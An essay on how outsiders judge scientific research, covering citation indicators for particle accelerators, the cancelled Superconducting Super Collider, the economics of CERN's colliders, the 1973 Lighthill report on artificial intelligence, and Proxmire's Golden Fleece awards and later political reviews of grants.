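By the 1980s science budgets had stopped growing, as Weinberg had expected, and a few giant laboratories were taking much of the money. John Irvine and Ben Martin, who studied science policy at the University of Sussex, argued in *Evaluating Big Science* (1985) that this made ordinary peer review unreliable. Nearly every expert who could advise a funder on one of the world's few big accelerators uses either that machine or a rival. Irvine and Martin wanted figures on past performance that officials and politicians could read for themselves.

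They called their approach the method of "converging partial indicators". They counted a laboratory's papers and the citations to them, and interviewed physicists. Each indicator is partial because it reflects a laboratory's contribution to knowledge along with other things, such as its size or publication habits. They compared only similar laboratories, which published in the same journals, and they trusted a result more when the indicators agreed.

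Their clearest comparison was between CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which started in 1959, and the very similar Alternating Gradient Synchrotron at Brookhaven in New York, which started a few months later. They interviewed 182 physicists from 11 countries, and 169 of them scored the machines out of ten.

| Measure | CERN | Brookhaven |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the field's citations, 1964 | 14.5% | 23% |
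| Share of the field's citations, 1968 | 26% | 26.5% |
| Papers cited at least 30 times in a year, 1965–68 | 1 | 12 |
| Physicists' score for discoveries | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Physicists' score for precise measurement | 8.5 | 7.2 |

CERN had produced more papers and better measurements, but Brookhaven had made the discoveries, including three major ones in the 1960s that were within reach of both machines. About half of the physicists who explained the difference said the Americans had been bolder. Over half blamed CERN's need to represent 12 member states on its committees, which made its choice of experiments slow and cautious. By the early 1980s the figures pointed to a European revival.

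Some scientists opposed the early work, and critics complained that officials would apply such figures mechanically. Irvine and Martin replied that the figures should inform peer review and could not replace it. They also accepted that a mistaken paper can attract many citations, and that laboratories might learn to publish and cite in ways that improved their scores. Citation counts also miss work whose importance nobody has noticed yet.

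I think the agreement between the indicators proves less than it seems to, because physicists write the papers, supply the citations and answer the interviewers. If the whole field overrates a result, its members will cite it and praise it in interviews, and all the indicators will agree. The method is a good way for an outsider to learn what physicists think of one another's laboratories. It does not help answer Weinberg's question of whether particle physics deserves the money more than molecular biology does, because it only compares laboratories within the same field.

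Another complaint was that past performance is a poor guide to how the next machine will do. So Irvine and Martin asked why some accelerators had done better than others, and used the answers to draw up 13 criteria for judging new ones. Based on CERN's technical record, they expected its new collider, which smashed protons into antiprotons, to overcome its difficulties. In 1983 physicists using it discovered the W and Z particles. They were less hopeful about ISABELLE, a collider at Brookhaven, where engineers were struggling with the magnets. The government abandoned it later in 1983 after spending $200 million. The 1985 article describes these judgements after the results were known, which makes any forecaster look better, but outsiders can at least check a laboratory's record of building things.

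### The Superconducting Super Collider

APS's *October 1993* traces the Superconducting Super Collider to a cancelled project at Brookhaven. American physicists called for the new machine in 1983. Engineering & Science (1995) describes a plan to collide two beams of protons at an energy of 40 trillion electron volts in a tunnel about 52 miles around. The beams would have had 60 times the energy of those in CERN's collider.

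The scientific case was strong. The accepted theory of particles needed something to explain why particles have mass, most likely a particle called the Higgs boson, and physicists had good reason to think that a machine of this size would find it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*, physicists promised the greatest progress in their field since quantum mechanics. They also appealed to national pride. Irvine, Martin and colleagues (1986) quote Sheldon Glashow and Leon Lederman, two leading American particle physicists, complaining that their country's accomplishments increasingly belonged in the past or conditional tense, while Europe's belonged in the present.

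Opposition came from scientists in neighbouring fields. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who worked on the physics of solids, told Congress that discoveries at such energies would make no difference to the study of ordinary matter, and that particle physics was no more fundamental than other sciences. Steven Weinberg, a particle theorist and no relation of Alvin, replied that anyone who keeps asking why things are as they are will end up at the laws of particles. Each was partly right, and their disagreement was much the same as the one in the letters of 1964.

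Congress had therefore got the outside opinion that Alvin Weinberg recommended, but it came from people who competed for the same funds. *Critiques of Big Science* (Martin, 2021) describes how such debates exposed rivalries between disciplines. A rival's argument may still be correct, but a senator who could not follow the physics could not tell how much of Anderson's opposition came from his judgement of the science and how much from his field's need for money. When Congress cancelled the collider, it did not give the savings to solid-state physics.

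Every member of Congress could understand the price. The estimate was $4.4 billion when President Reagan approved the project, according to Physics Today (1994). APS reports that it was $5.9 billion when construction started in 1989 and nearly $11 billion by 1993. Among other changes, designers had enlarged the magnet opening that the beam passed through. By May 1992, the Cato Institute's *Super Boondoggle* was attacking the project as an $11 billion machine that would satisfy the curiosity of a few.

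Outside money was also slow to arrive. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* reports that the plan depended on $2.6 billion from foreign governments and the host state. Texas had delivered $400 million of the $900 million it promised by the time the project ended, and other countries had contributed very little. The project also never had a fully working system for tracking costs and schedules, so managers could not see how large the overruns were.

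Congress cancelled the collider in October 1993. By then it had cost about $2 billion, and workers had dug 14.7 miles of tunnel. Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, concludes that the project was more than American particle physicists could manage, and that a smaller machine would have been much more achievable. If he is right, Congress made a defensible judgement about a construction project, and we can infer little from the vote about the value of the physics.

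In 2012 physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson with the Large Hadron Collider, a less powerful machine than the Super Collider would have been, built in a tunnel that CERN already had. Canceling the Super Collider therefore probably delayed the discovery by some years. No one yet knows whether it would also have found something that the Large Hadron Collider cannot.

### A price for the Large Hadron Collider

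Economists had been trying for some time to measure CERN's economic return. Schmied (1987), in *About the quantification of the economic impact of public investments*, reported field studies of the extra sales that CERN and the European Space Agency brought to industry. Sales are a poor measure of benefit, though, because a firm that sells an extra €100 of magnets and spends €90 making them gains only €10.

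Massimo Florio, Stefano Forte and Emanuela Sirtori made a fuller estimate in 2016 in *Forecasting the socio-economic impact of the Large Hadron Collider*. They put the collider's total cost up to 2025 at about €13.5 billion and its benefits at about €16.4 billion, a net gain of €2.9 billion. They then varied their assumptions in thousands of simulations and estimated about a 90% chance that the benefits would exceed the cost.

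Two benefits make up about two-thirds of the total. Students and young researchers who train at the collider go on to earn more, which the analysis values at about €5.5 billion. Firms that supply CERN, and others that use its technology, gain about €5.3 billion from what they learn. Public enjoyment, including from visits and websites, adds about €2.1 billion. The scientific papers add only about €0.3 billion, because the analysis values a paper roughly by the cost of the time spent on it, regardless of how important its findings are.

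Another €3.2 billion or so of the estimated benefits is what taxpayers would pay simply for the knowledge to exist. The team based this figure on a survey of about a thousand university students in four countries, a small and unusually educated sample for estimating what a whole continent wants. Without this €3.2 billion, the collider's estimated costs would exceed its benefits by about €0.3 billion.

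Nobody knows what uses the discoveries may have, so the analysis values those uses at zero. This is cautious and avoids guessing about technologies based on the Higgs boson, but it also means the total would have been nearly the same if the collider had found nothing. In effect, the analysis values CERN for training people, buying from companies and attracting visitors. Another large scientific project might provide those benefits equally well. The analysis also compares the collider with having no collider, while a finance minister would want to compare it with the best other use of €13.5 billion.

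### The Future Circular Collider

The Future Circular Collider, CERN's proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider, would need a new tunnel about 91 kilometres long. In a feasibility study published in March 2025, CERN estimated that the first stage would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. From the late 2040s, that stage would collide electrons with their antiparticles to measure the Higgs boson and other known particles far more precisely. A more powerful proton collider could follow in the same tunnel in the 2070s.

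Supporters hope that precise measurements will reveal small departures from the accepted theory. They also argue that physicists should explore because they cannot know what is there. Digital Science's *CERN 2070* reports the physicist Jon Butterworth's view that researchers often explore the unknown, and compares colliders with telescopes aimed at the distant universe. Others worry that CERN's skilled staff will disperse if nothing is ready when the Large Hadron Collider closes in the early 2040s, and that China will take the lead. The argument about China became somewhat weaker in late 2025, when Chinese physicists said that their proposed collider would not be in the country's next five-year plan.

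The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has long argued that a bigger collider is a poor investment. The Standard Model required something like the Higgs boson at energies the Large Hadron Collider could reach, but it gives no comparable guarantee of a discovery at the next machine. The Large Hadron Collider has so far found none of the other new particles that many theorists had hoped for. Some particle physicists would prefer a cheaper linear collider, or a new machine in the existing tunnel. Environmental groups object to the electricity the bigger collider would use and the rock that would be excavated to build it. An official from Germany, CERN's largest contributor, said in 2024 that the plan was unaffordable.

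I think Alvin Weinberg would have graded the proposal much as he graded high-energy physics in 1963. The researchers are excellent, cosmologists are the main scientists in neighbouring fields waiting for the results, and the direct technological merit is close to zero. International cooperation, for which he was willing to raise the grade, is now the field's normal way of working. But at 15 billion francs the proposal would hardly qualify for his exemption for cheap science, and "we don't know what we'll find until we look" is equally true of much smaller instruments.

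In December 2025 the group advising CERN's council on European strategy recommended the collider as the laboratory's next major project, with a reduced version as the fallback. Private donors pledged about $1 billion that month, roughly a twentieth of the cost of the first stage. CERN still had to find most of the remaining money when Mark Thomson became its director-general in January 2026. It has been aiming for a decision by its member states around 2028, so that it knows who will fund the collider before construction starts.

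## The Lighthill report, an outsider's verdict on artificial intelligence in 1973

Weinberg wanted judges from neighbouring fields to sit on review panels beside the specialists. In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, went further and asked one outsider, James Lighthill, to assess the whole of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence in people. Lighthill held Newton's old chair of mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluid flow. He finished his report in July 1972, and the council printed it with four replies the next year as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He judged that the central part of AI research was failing, and he doubted that AI was a single field.

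### Why the council chose an outsider

The council already had reports from specialists and was getting more and more applications for AI research from engineers, mathematicians and biologists. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an independent view from someone with broad experience. Lighthill agreed to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and conversation, to help other lay people on the council better understand the specialist reports.

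Money and personal quarrels also played a part. In *Brain boxes*, Bushell (2025) writes that the council worried that British AI was not delivering what researchers had promised, while the two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, were asking for expensive American computers. In his history *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, Howe (2007), a former head of the department there, puts more weight on the quarrels. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, wanted to find out how to build intelligent robots, while his colleagues Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Richard Gregory wanted to use computers to understand the mind. Gregory left in 1970, but the disputes continued, and Howe says the council called in Lighthill because it had heard about them.

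Lighthill was less neutral than he looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council steered him at the outset. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had run the government's aircraft research establishment, so people very likely knew he held this view.

Lighthill charged the council for 39 full days of work, at £12.60 a day. He named about fifty people, from neurobiologists to computer scientists, whose writings, letters or conversation had helped him. Michie objected that Lighthill had only read the work of the leading Americans on the list, such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. Michie also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robots.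 Lighthill gave few references, which made his judgements hard to check.

### Three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose:

- A, advanced automation: machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, translating, assembling products or working out chemical structures.
- C, computer-based study of the central nervous system: computer models that psychologists and biologists can test against data on people and animals.
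- B, building robots, or the "bridge": machines that mimic human abilities without doing a useful job, such as programs that play chess or stack blocks on a table.

Lighthill thought the aims of categories A and C were clear but had little to do with each other. Automation (A) belonged with engineering, and models of the brain (C) belonged with biology and psychology. AI could be one field only if category B connected them by supplying methods to engineers and theories to brain researchers. He concluded that it supplied too little to either group. He expected that over the next 25 years A and C would move closer to their neighbouring fields, B would lose prestige and then money, and AI would break up.

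The scheme was partly Michie's own. Agar found that in an earlier report to the same council, Michie had drawn the subject as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, study of the nervous system at the other, and a question mark on the bridge between them.

Lighthill found some good work in A and C. The DENDRAL program inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements because its designers had given it much detailed knowledge of chemistry. But he thought AI methods were doing worse than ordinary engineering. A British firm had used conventional control technology to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and had satisfied regulators that the system would fail less than once in ten million landings. Machine translation had used up enormous sums to little effect. Chess programs played like good club amateurs after 25 years of work, and he thought a general-purpose problem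 solver was "as remote as ever".

Lighthill made a partial exception for a program written by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The program could discuss a table-top of imaginary blocks in ordinary English and carry out instructions to move them. Lighthill admired it, but noted that a large computer could only just keep up a slow conversation about a few blocks. He doubted that the method would extend to a wider world.

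### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs searched for a route to a goal by listing the possible first steps, then the possible second steps after each of those, and so on until they found one that worked. If there are *b* choices at every step, a program that looks *d* steps ahead must examine *b* to the power *d* sequences.

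Suppose a chess program must consider 30 legal moves at each turn, whether its own or its opponent's. The right-hand column shows what happens if a rule lets it ignore all but five of them.

| Turns ahead | Sequences with 30 choices | Sequences with 5 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 25 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 625 |
| 6 | 729 million | 15,625 |
| 8 | 656 billion | 390,625 |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 9.8 million |

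A computer that checks a million sequences a second takes about 12 minutes to look six turns ahead, a week to look eight ahead, and nearly 19 years to look ten ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two turns further in the same time. With five choices per turn, the slower computer can look ten turns ahead in ten seconds.

The program therefore depends on the rule that discards the other 25 moves. AI researchers called such rules of thumb heuristics. Lighthill observed that people had to supply new heuristics for every subject, and concluded that the intelligence in the programs was largely human. A program with general knowledge would face far more combinations than a chess player does, and nobody had a general rule for reducing them.

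### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, accepted the three categories but said that B should stand for "basic". Researchers in B wanted to know what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not animals use them or factories need them. He argued that most of the new ideas in AI had come from this work, including programming languages that researchers in A and C used. He also defended robots, because researchers had not realised how messy real images are, or how much processing people do without noticing, until they connected a camera to a computer.

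Sutherland replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that the point of their research was to look for good heuristics. Nobody could yet know how much these could achieve. But he conceded that much British work was about seven years behind the best American laboratories, and he advised against spending a large sum at once.

Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill. He pointed out that several ideas credited to AI had come from elsewhere, and thought it would be equally disastrous to cut off funding for everything called AI or to give it privileged access to money. Longuet-Higgins also sided with Lighthill, against his own Edinburgh colleague Michie. He thought AI was scientifically valuable mainly for studying human thought, a study he proposed to call "cognitive science", though he saw a place for some general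 research of the kind Sutherland wanted.

Michie compared his robots to wind tunnels. Engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics, and it is those theories, not the wind tunnels, that connect aircraft design with the study of bird flight. He thought a theory of intelligence could connect A and C in the same way, although he admitted that the theory was still primitive. He also wanted researchers to choose their own problems and asked for the American computer.

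In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate between Lighthill, Michie, Gregory and McCarthy at the Royal Institution in London. The recording is available in AIAI, University of Edinburgh's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017). McCarthy ran one of the leading American laboratories, at Stanford. In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), he defined AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from their applications and from how brains carry them out. He complained that Lighthill had not mentioned this aim, even to reject it.

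McCarthy expanded on this in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his response to the report. He argued that chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so researchers can study looking ahead for its own sake. He thought the landing system was a poor comparison because it had radio beams and a clear runway to work with, whereas a machine that had to find a dirt strip and avoid the cows on it would need AI. But he also criticized his own field, writing that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program worked. He rated AI's progress as only moderate.

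### What happened to the money

Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report. Howe describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics that lasted about ten years. Neither gives figures for grants, and the best number available is a count of staff at Edinburgh. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) reports that the AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. The number rose to 15 after 1983, when the government's Alvey programme put new money into computing.

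The report was not the only cause of the decline. The quarrels at Edinburgh were older than the report, and the university reorganised AI in 1974 after its own inquiry, which recommended keeping the research. Michie got a separate unit and Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex. Two leading theorists transferred to the university's computer science group in 1979, so the figure of four may exaggerate how much research was lost. Those who stayed did important work, including a version of the programming language Prolog that influenced Japan's large computing programme in the 1980s.

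In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill claimed that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". That is hard to reconcile with a review from the same year, in which Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer called for significant upgrades to Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

Popular histories blame Lighthill for an "AI winter", a phrase that AI researchers began using in the 1980s. The evidence that he caused cuts in Britain is reasonably good, though nobody can say how much money the council would have given without him. He was not responsible for the cuts in the United States. Howe thinks he damaged confidence there too, though less, but American funders had their own reasons. In 1969, three years before Lighthill finished writing, Congress had told the Defense Department to pay only for research with a direct relationship to a military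 function.

### Was he right in 1973?

Lighthill described the state of AI fairly accurately. Respected scientists had written to him that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s, and he was right not to believe them. He was also right that the successful programs worked because people had given them a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject. McCarthy and Sutherland disputed his conclusions far more than these facts.

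Lighthill's case against category B was much weaker. He defined it as work that served neither automation nor the study of the brain, then criticized it for contributing too little to either. One could dismiss geometry the same way by judging it on how well it connects surveying with the study of eyesight.

A program cannot examine everything because of the combinatorial explosion, but it might still learn for itself what to ignore. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a draughts program that got better at evaluating positions with practice. Michie had built a machine out of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses by making moves that led to wins more likely and moves that led to losses less likely. It needed a matchbox for each position, so nobody could have built one for chess. A fair-minded reader in 1973 could have taken the matchboxes as a sign of promise or as another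 example of the problem Lighthill described.

When the evidence is this uncertain, small and varied bets make more sense than a general verdict. Sutherland proposed something close to that. He wanted the council to send students to the best American laboratories and to support any really able people in Britain for five to seven years. This was better advice than Lighthill's, and it took his criticisms into account.

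### What happened after 1973

Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, and his predictions held up well within that limit. McCarthy had bet £250 that a computer would play much better chess by 1978, and he lost. The AI programs that companies bought in the 1980s mostly held expert knowledge of one narrow subject, and researchers in vision, speech and robotics increasingly worked separately. Even the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on very fast search and a human-tuned method of evaluating positions, much as Lighthill had described.

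Later systems made his conclusions outdated. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned which moves were worth examining by playing against itself. The number of possible games had not shrunk, but the program could ignore nearly all of them. Large language models now translate, answer questions and write computer programs across a huge range of subjects. They get most of their knowledge from text, so nobody has to enter it by hand.

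Both kinds of system use artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. Lighthill would have put early research on these networks in category C, which he wanted to support. In 1969 Longuet-Higgins and two colleagues at Edinburgh published a network that learned to associate pairs of patterns. Longuet-Higgins also supervised the doctoral thesis of Geoffrey Hinton, who later did much to make neural networks practical. Following Lighthill's categories would therefore have protected one of the right groups. But he valued such work because it might help biologists and psychologists, and he expected it to move further away from automation, his category A. Neural networks became important because researchers used them for practical tasks, which connected the two categories.

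Lighthill's categories would have been a worse guide to other ancestors of present systems. Programs that learn to play games, as Michie's matchboxes did, fell into category B. Speech recognition was in A, but Lighthill thought the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Speech researchers later developed statistical methods for predicting the next word, and language models grew partly out of these. He was right about Winograd's program, though. Its hand-written rules never extended far beyond the blocks, and few of today's systems draw much on it.

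It is not clear that AI researchers would have chosen better than Lighthill. A panel of leading ones in 1973 would probably have given B more money, but might well have spent it on the wrong things. McCarthy thought it implausible that assemblies of brain cells would learn much without additional organisation, and he saw little connection between the structure of a neuron and higher thought. Sutherland's favourite examples of progress were languages for writing knowledge into programs by hand.

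### A clever judge from another field

Lighthill was good at the parts of the job that needed general scientific experience. He could compare promises with results, ask whether a cheaper method already did the same work, and press researchers to say what they were trying to achieve. Longuet-Higgins thought these questions were the most valuable part of the report. An enthusiast inside the field might not have asked them so bluntly.

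Lighthill was much less able to tell an unsolved problem from a permanent obstacle, a difficulty that outside academics reviewing AI safety research also face. His skill as a mathematician may have made this worse, because the combinatorial explosion is a mathematical argument, and he could follow it more easily than he could judge the researchers' ideas for getting round it. He had no stake in AI, but he had his own belief about what good research looks like, and the council had nobody working beside him to question it.

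Lighthill wrote, for instance, that the human skill in a chess program lay mainly in its formula for scoring positions. McCarthy replied that experiments had shown that choosing which moves to examine mattered even more, since programs usually went wrong by never examining the right line of play. That choice keeps the combinatorial explosion under control, so the mistake affected Lighthill's central argument. A mixed panel of the kind Weinberg recommended would have included someone who could correct him before the report went to the council.

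## The Golden Fleece awards and political review of research grants

Lighthill spent 39 working days on artificial intelligence before he judged it, but politicians and voters who judge research grants often see little more than a title and a cost. Some titles are easy to mock. The best-known mockery came from William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, who gave a monthly "Golden Fleece" award from 1975 to 1988 for what he considered the worst waste of public money. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Fleece Award* puts the total at 168.

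### How Proxmire chose his targets

Proxmire's aides spent hours researching each award, often after a tip from someone inside a federal agency. His biographer, Kasparek (2019), writes in an excerpt from *Proxmire* that the office agreed on a winner and Proxmire added the humour. One of his favourite awards went to the army for spending $6,000 on a 17-page guide to buying Worcestershire sauce. The Association for Psychological Science's *All That's Gold Does Not Glitter* reports that only a minority of awards went to research, but that those for studies of behaviour got the most sensational press.

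The first award went to the National Science Foundation for an $84,000 study of why people fall in love. Proxmire objected that science could not answer the question and that he did not want the answer. A senator was entitled to the second objection, since voters may decide that some knowledge is not worth funding, but the first was a claim about psychology that he had no means of checking. In his newsletter, he compared the question to "what is infinity", though mathematicians had been making good progress on that question since the 1870s.

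Proxmire also got facts wrong. In 1976 he mocked the psychologist Robert Baron for studying the effect of "scantily clad women" on Chicago's drivers. Baron, who was studying heat and aggression, told reporters that the research had not cost taxpayers anything. Proxmire backed off when the press turned against him.

### Ronald Hutchinson's monkeys

The second award, in April 1975, concerned Ronald Hutchinson, who directed research at a state mental hospital in Kalamazoo, Michigan. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), he was looking for an objective measure of aggression and studied how animals clenched their jaws under stress. The Court noted that NASA and the navy hoped the work would help with crews confined for long periods in space or under the sea. Crew members may not admit they are angry, so a physical sign of anger could be useful.

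Proxmire's aide Morton Schwartz, a former economics professor, read Hutchinson's reports to NASA and contacted the agencies that had funded him. *Ronald R. Hutchinson v. William Proxmire* (Castle, 1978), an appeals court opinion, mentions letters from agencies, some supporting this kind of research and others criticising Hutchinson's technique and costs. Schwartz also telephoned Hutchinson, who protested that the summary of his research was inaccurate and incomplete.

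In the press release, which is what the public saw, Proxmire put the cost at almost $500,000, although the grants he itemised add up to about $431,000. Among the findings he listed was that monkeys get angry when shocked. Almost any experiment on behaviour looks worthless when someone reports only its least surprising result. He did not explain why NASA wanted to measure anger. He also left out the agencies' technical criticisms, which would have made a better argument than his jokes, and called the research's worthlessness "transparent".

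Hutchinson alleged that Schwartz then called the agencies and urged them to stop funding him. Irion writes in *What Proxmire's Golden Fleece Did For--And To--Science* that Hutchinson's funders withdrew one by one over the next two years. In April 1976 Hutchinson sued for $8 million.

The US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate. The lower courts extended this protection to the press release. They also treated Hutchinson as a public figure, who could win only by proving that Proxmire had known his statements were false or had recklessly ignored the possibility. On 26 June 1979, the Supreme Court rejected both conclusions. It held that the protection does not cover senators' press releases and newsletters. It also held that Hutchinson was not a public figure, because the controversy about his research began with Proxmire's award, and receiving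 a public grant does not give a researcher that status.

The justices did not decide whether Proxmire had libelled Hutchinson, and they had no reason to judge the research. The two men settled in March 1980, and Proxmire paid $10,000 plus about $5,000 in court costs. Proxmire told the Senate that Hutchinson had not made a personal fortune and that he knew of no evidence that agencies had paid for the same work twice, but he never withdrew his opinion of the research. Kasparek writes that later awards avoided naming people and tended to concern embarrassing expenses more than the merits of research.

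Although Proxmire could not cancel grants, he could frighten the officials who awarded them. In a 1980 newspaper column, *Senator William Proxmire and the Golden Fleece*, Cowen complained that officials had begun to ask "Will this play for Proxmire?" as well as whether a project was worth doing. Nobody counted the projects they turned down for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown. Losing funding can also affect a project's later influence, which makes it hard to check whether Proxmire judged the research correctly. If Hutchinson's work had little influence after 1977, the loss of his grants may be part of the reason.

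### From the screwworm to the Golden Goose

In April 2012 Jim Cooper, a Democratic congressman, launched a prize in response to Proxmire's awards, with colleagues from both parties and several scientific organisations. *The Golden Goose Award*, a page from his office, describes it as a prize for federally funded research that seemed odd or obscure at the time and later proved valuable. The 2016 prize went to Edward Knipling and Raymond Bushland, two entomologists at the US Department of Agriculture, for work on the mating habits of the screwworm fly.

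The screwworm fly lays its eggs in the wounds of living animals, and its larvae can kill a grown cow in less than two weeks. In the late 1930s Knipling noticed that females seemed to mate only once, while males mated repeatedly. A female that mated with a sterile male would therefore leave no offspring. Bushland had already found a cheap way to breed flies in huge numbers, so the two men needed only a way to sterilise them.

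The method becomes more effective as the wild population shrinks. Suppose an area has a million wild females and a million wild males, and each fertile mating produces five daughters and five sons that survive. Aircraft release nine million sterile males in every generation. At first one female in ten finds a fertile mate, so the next generation has 500,000 females. There are then 18 sterile males for every wild one, and the number of females falls to about 130,000, then to under 10,000, then to about 50 over the next three generations.

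*The Sex Life of the Screwworm Fly* (2016), published by the Golden Goose Award, recounts that other entomologists laughed at Knipling's idea and told him he could never castrate enough flies. The idea lay unused for over a decade. In 1950 he read an article by the geneticist Hermann Muller, who had shown that radiation made fruit flies sterile. Knipling wrote to Muller, who replied, "I know nothing of screwworms, but your theory is sound." Bushland tried an army hospital's X-ray machine and then switched to radioactive cobalt. In the mid-1950s the team released sterile males over the Caribbean island of Curaçao, and within three months it could find no fertile eggs.

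The entomologists who laughed knew far more about flies than any senator, but a geneticist from a neighbouring field judged the principle better than they had, much as Weinberg would have hoped. The test on Curaçao then produced a result that goat farmers could check.

By 1966 the campaign had cleared the fly from the United States, and by 2006 from Central America as far south as Panama. According to the Golden Goose Award, the research cost about $250,000 and the savings were over $200 million a year at 1950s prices. That is an annual return of 800 to one, but it leaves out the cost of the fly factories and the aircraft. The benefit was also not permanent. In June 2026 the fly was found in a Texas calf, as APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States* announced. It was the state's first case since 1966. WTOP's *Screwworm fly detected in Texas decades after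 cattle threat was largely eradicated* (2026) reports that the government was already releasing sterile flies and had begun building a $750 million factory to breed more. Without adjusting for inflation, that factory alone costs 3,000 times as much as the research did, so the research was a small part of the total cost of controlling the fly.

The case also supports curiosity-driven research less strongly than it seems to. Knipling and Bushland worked for a department that wanted to get rid of a pest, so their research was mission-oriented. Muller's work on fruit flies came closer to pure curiosity, but the $250,000 does not include its cost. Alexander Serebrovsky in the Soviet Union and F. L. Vanderplank in East Africa independently had the idea of controlling insects through sterility, so someone else might have developed the method later.

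Even Proxmire's part in the story is doubtful. Scientific American says he mocked the study. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Miser, Not an Ideologue* calls it a typical Golden Fleece, but wrongly says the NSF funded it. The Golden Goose Award says only that the research came before his awards and that some members of Congress have ridiculed it since the 1950s.

### What a list of winners leaves out

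A committee of experts from scientific organisations picks the Golden Goose Award winners, according to the White House's *Basic Research, Game Changing Benefits*. The committee looks for odd-sounding research that succeeded. NSF (2024) counts 39 recipients between 2012 and 2024. The list has survivorship bias, since it would look the same whether the winners came from 400 odd-sounding grants or 400,000. John Eng, a winner whose study of Gila monster venom led to a diabetes drug, told Scientific American that a lot of research ends in no major discovery and that he didn't think anyone could predict which research would lead to one.

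The list shows that silly-sounding research is sometimes useful, but it does not show that such research is usually useful, or that politicians choose worse targets than they would by picking at random.

Proxmire's own list would be a better place to start, because he chose his targets before anyone knew how they would turn out. Investigators could match every research grant he mocked with grants of similar size that the same agency made in the same field and year. Judges who did not know which grants he had mocked could then compare the results. They would have to concentrate on work finished before each Golden Fleece award, since the publicity may have harmed later work.

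Even this comparison might settle little, because great successes are so rare. Suppose 40 of the 168 awards went to research, and one grant in 200 leads to something as valuable as the screwworm campaign. If Proxmire had picked grants at random, his list would still have had an 82% chance of containing no such success. The comparison would need thousands of grants, or a less demanding measure of success.

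### The case for lay scrutiny

Taxpayers fund the research and can reject bad projects only through the people they elect. Researchers also have an interest in defending one another's grants, which was Weinberg's complaint about panels of specialists. When the University of Wisconsin's faculty condemned Proxmire, they said he should criticise the NSF's policies and review criteria rather than individual projects. He conceded that they had a point and worked with the NSF to improve how it approved and reported grants. These improvements, which specialists had not brought about, were probably his most useful contribution to science.

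Senator Tom Coburn attacked the NSF's choices of grants in a 2011 report. A linguist looked into several of his examples in Language Log's *The Golden Fleece redivivus* and found that they relied on misunderstood descriptions or on results taken out of context. Some grants do look hard to defend, though. A critic who supported Coburn in a piece for the Hoover Institution described an investigator studying the ethics of nanotechnology who had interviewed researchers in their offices and recorded what was on their screen savers.

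Agencies can be evasive too. Senator James Lankford listed a study of what people ate in a medieval Tanzanian town under the title "Really Old Fish Bones". NSF (2023) began its defence by saying that the award trained a promising young scientist from a group underrepresented in science, and only later explained why the research mattered.

A layperson can judge whether the government should fund archaeology, whether an agency follows its own rules, and whether $6,000 is too much for instructions on buying sauce. It is much harder for a layperson to decide which of two archaeologists has the better research plan. Politicians have nevertheless continued to review individual grants. In 2003 the House of Representatives narrowly defeated an attempt to defund four medical research grants on sex-related topics.

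### From a list to cancellations

In October 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a staff report called *DEI: Division. Extremism. Ideology.* (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.) His staff had searched public descriptions of NSF grants from January 2021 to April 2024 for words related to race, gender, social status, social justice and environmental justice. They flagged 3,483 grants worth over $2 billion, including 27% of the new grants in early 2024. In February 2025 Cruz, by then the committee's chairman, released the list of grants.

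Journalists at ProPublica soon found odd entries. One grant was for research on the evolution of mint plants. Its description used "diversify" to refer to the plants and "female" to refer to a young scientist on the team. Another was for a device to stop severe bleeding, and mentioned "victims" and "trauma". The blogger Scott Alexander read a random sample of 100 grants and judged that about 40 fitted Cruz's description, 20 were borderline and 40 did not fit. These are one reader's judgements, but a random sample is much better evidence about the list than a few absurd examples. If his proportions hold for the 2024 grants, the 27% falls to between 11% and 16%, depending on whether borderline grants are counted.

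Many of the errors arose because Cruz's staff were searching for words that the government had encouraged applicants to write. The NSF requires applicants to explain how their work will benefit society, and Congress had named wider participation in science as one such benefit. A chemist proposing to study catalysts would therefore add a sentence about recruiting women or minority students.

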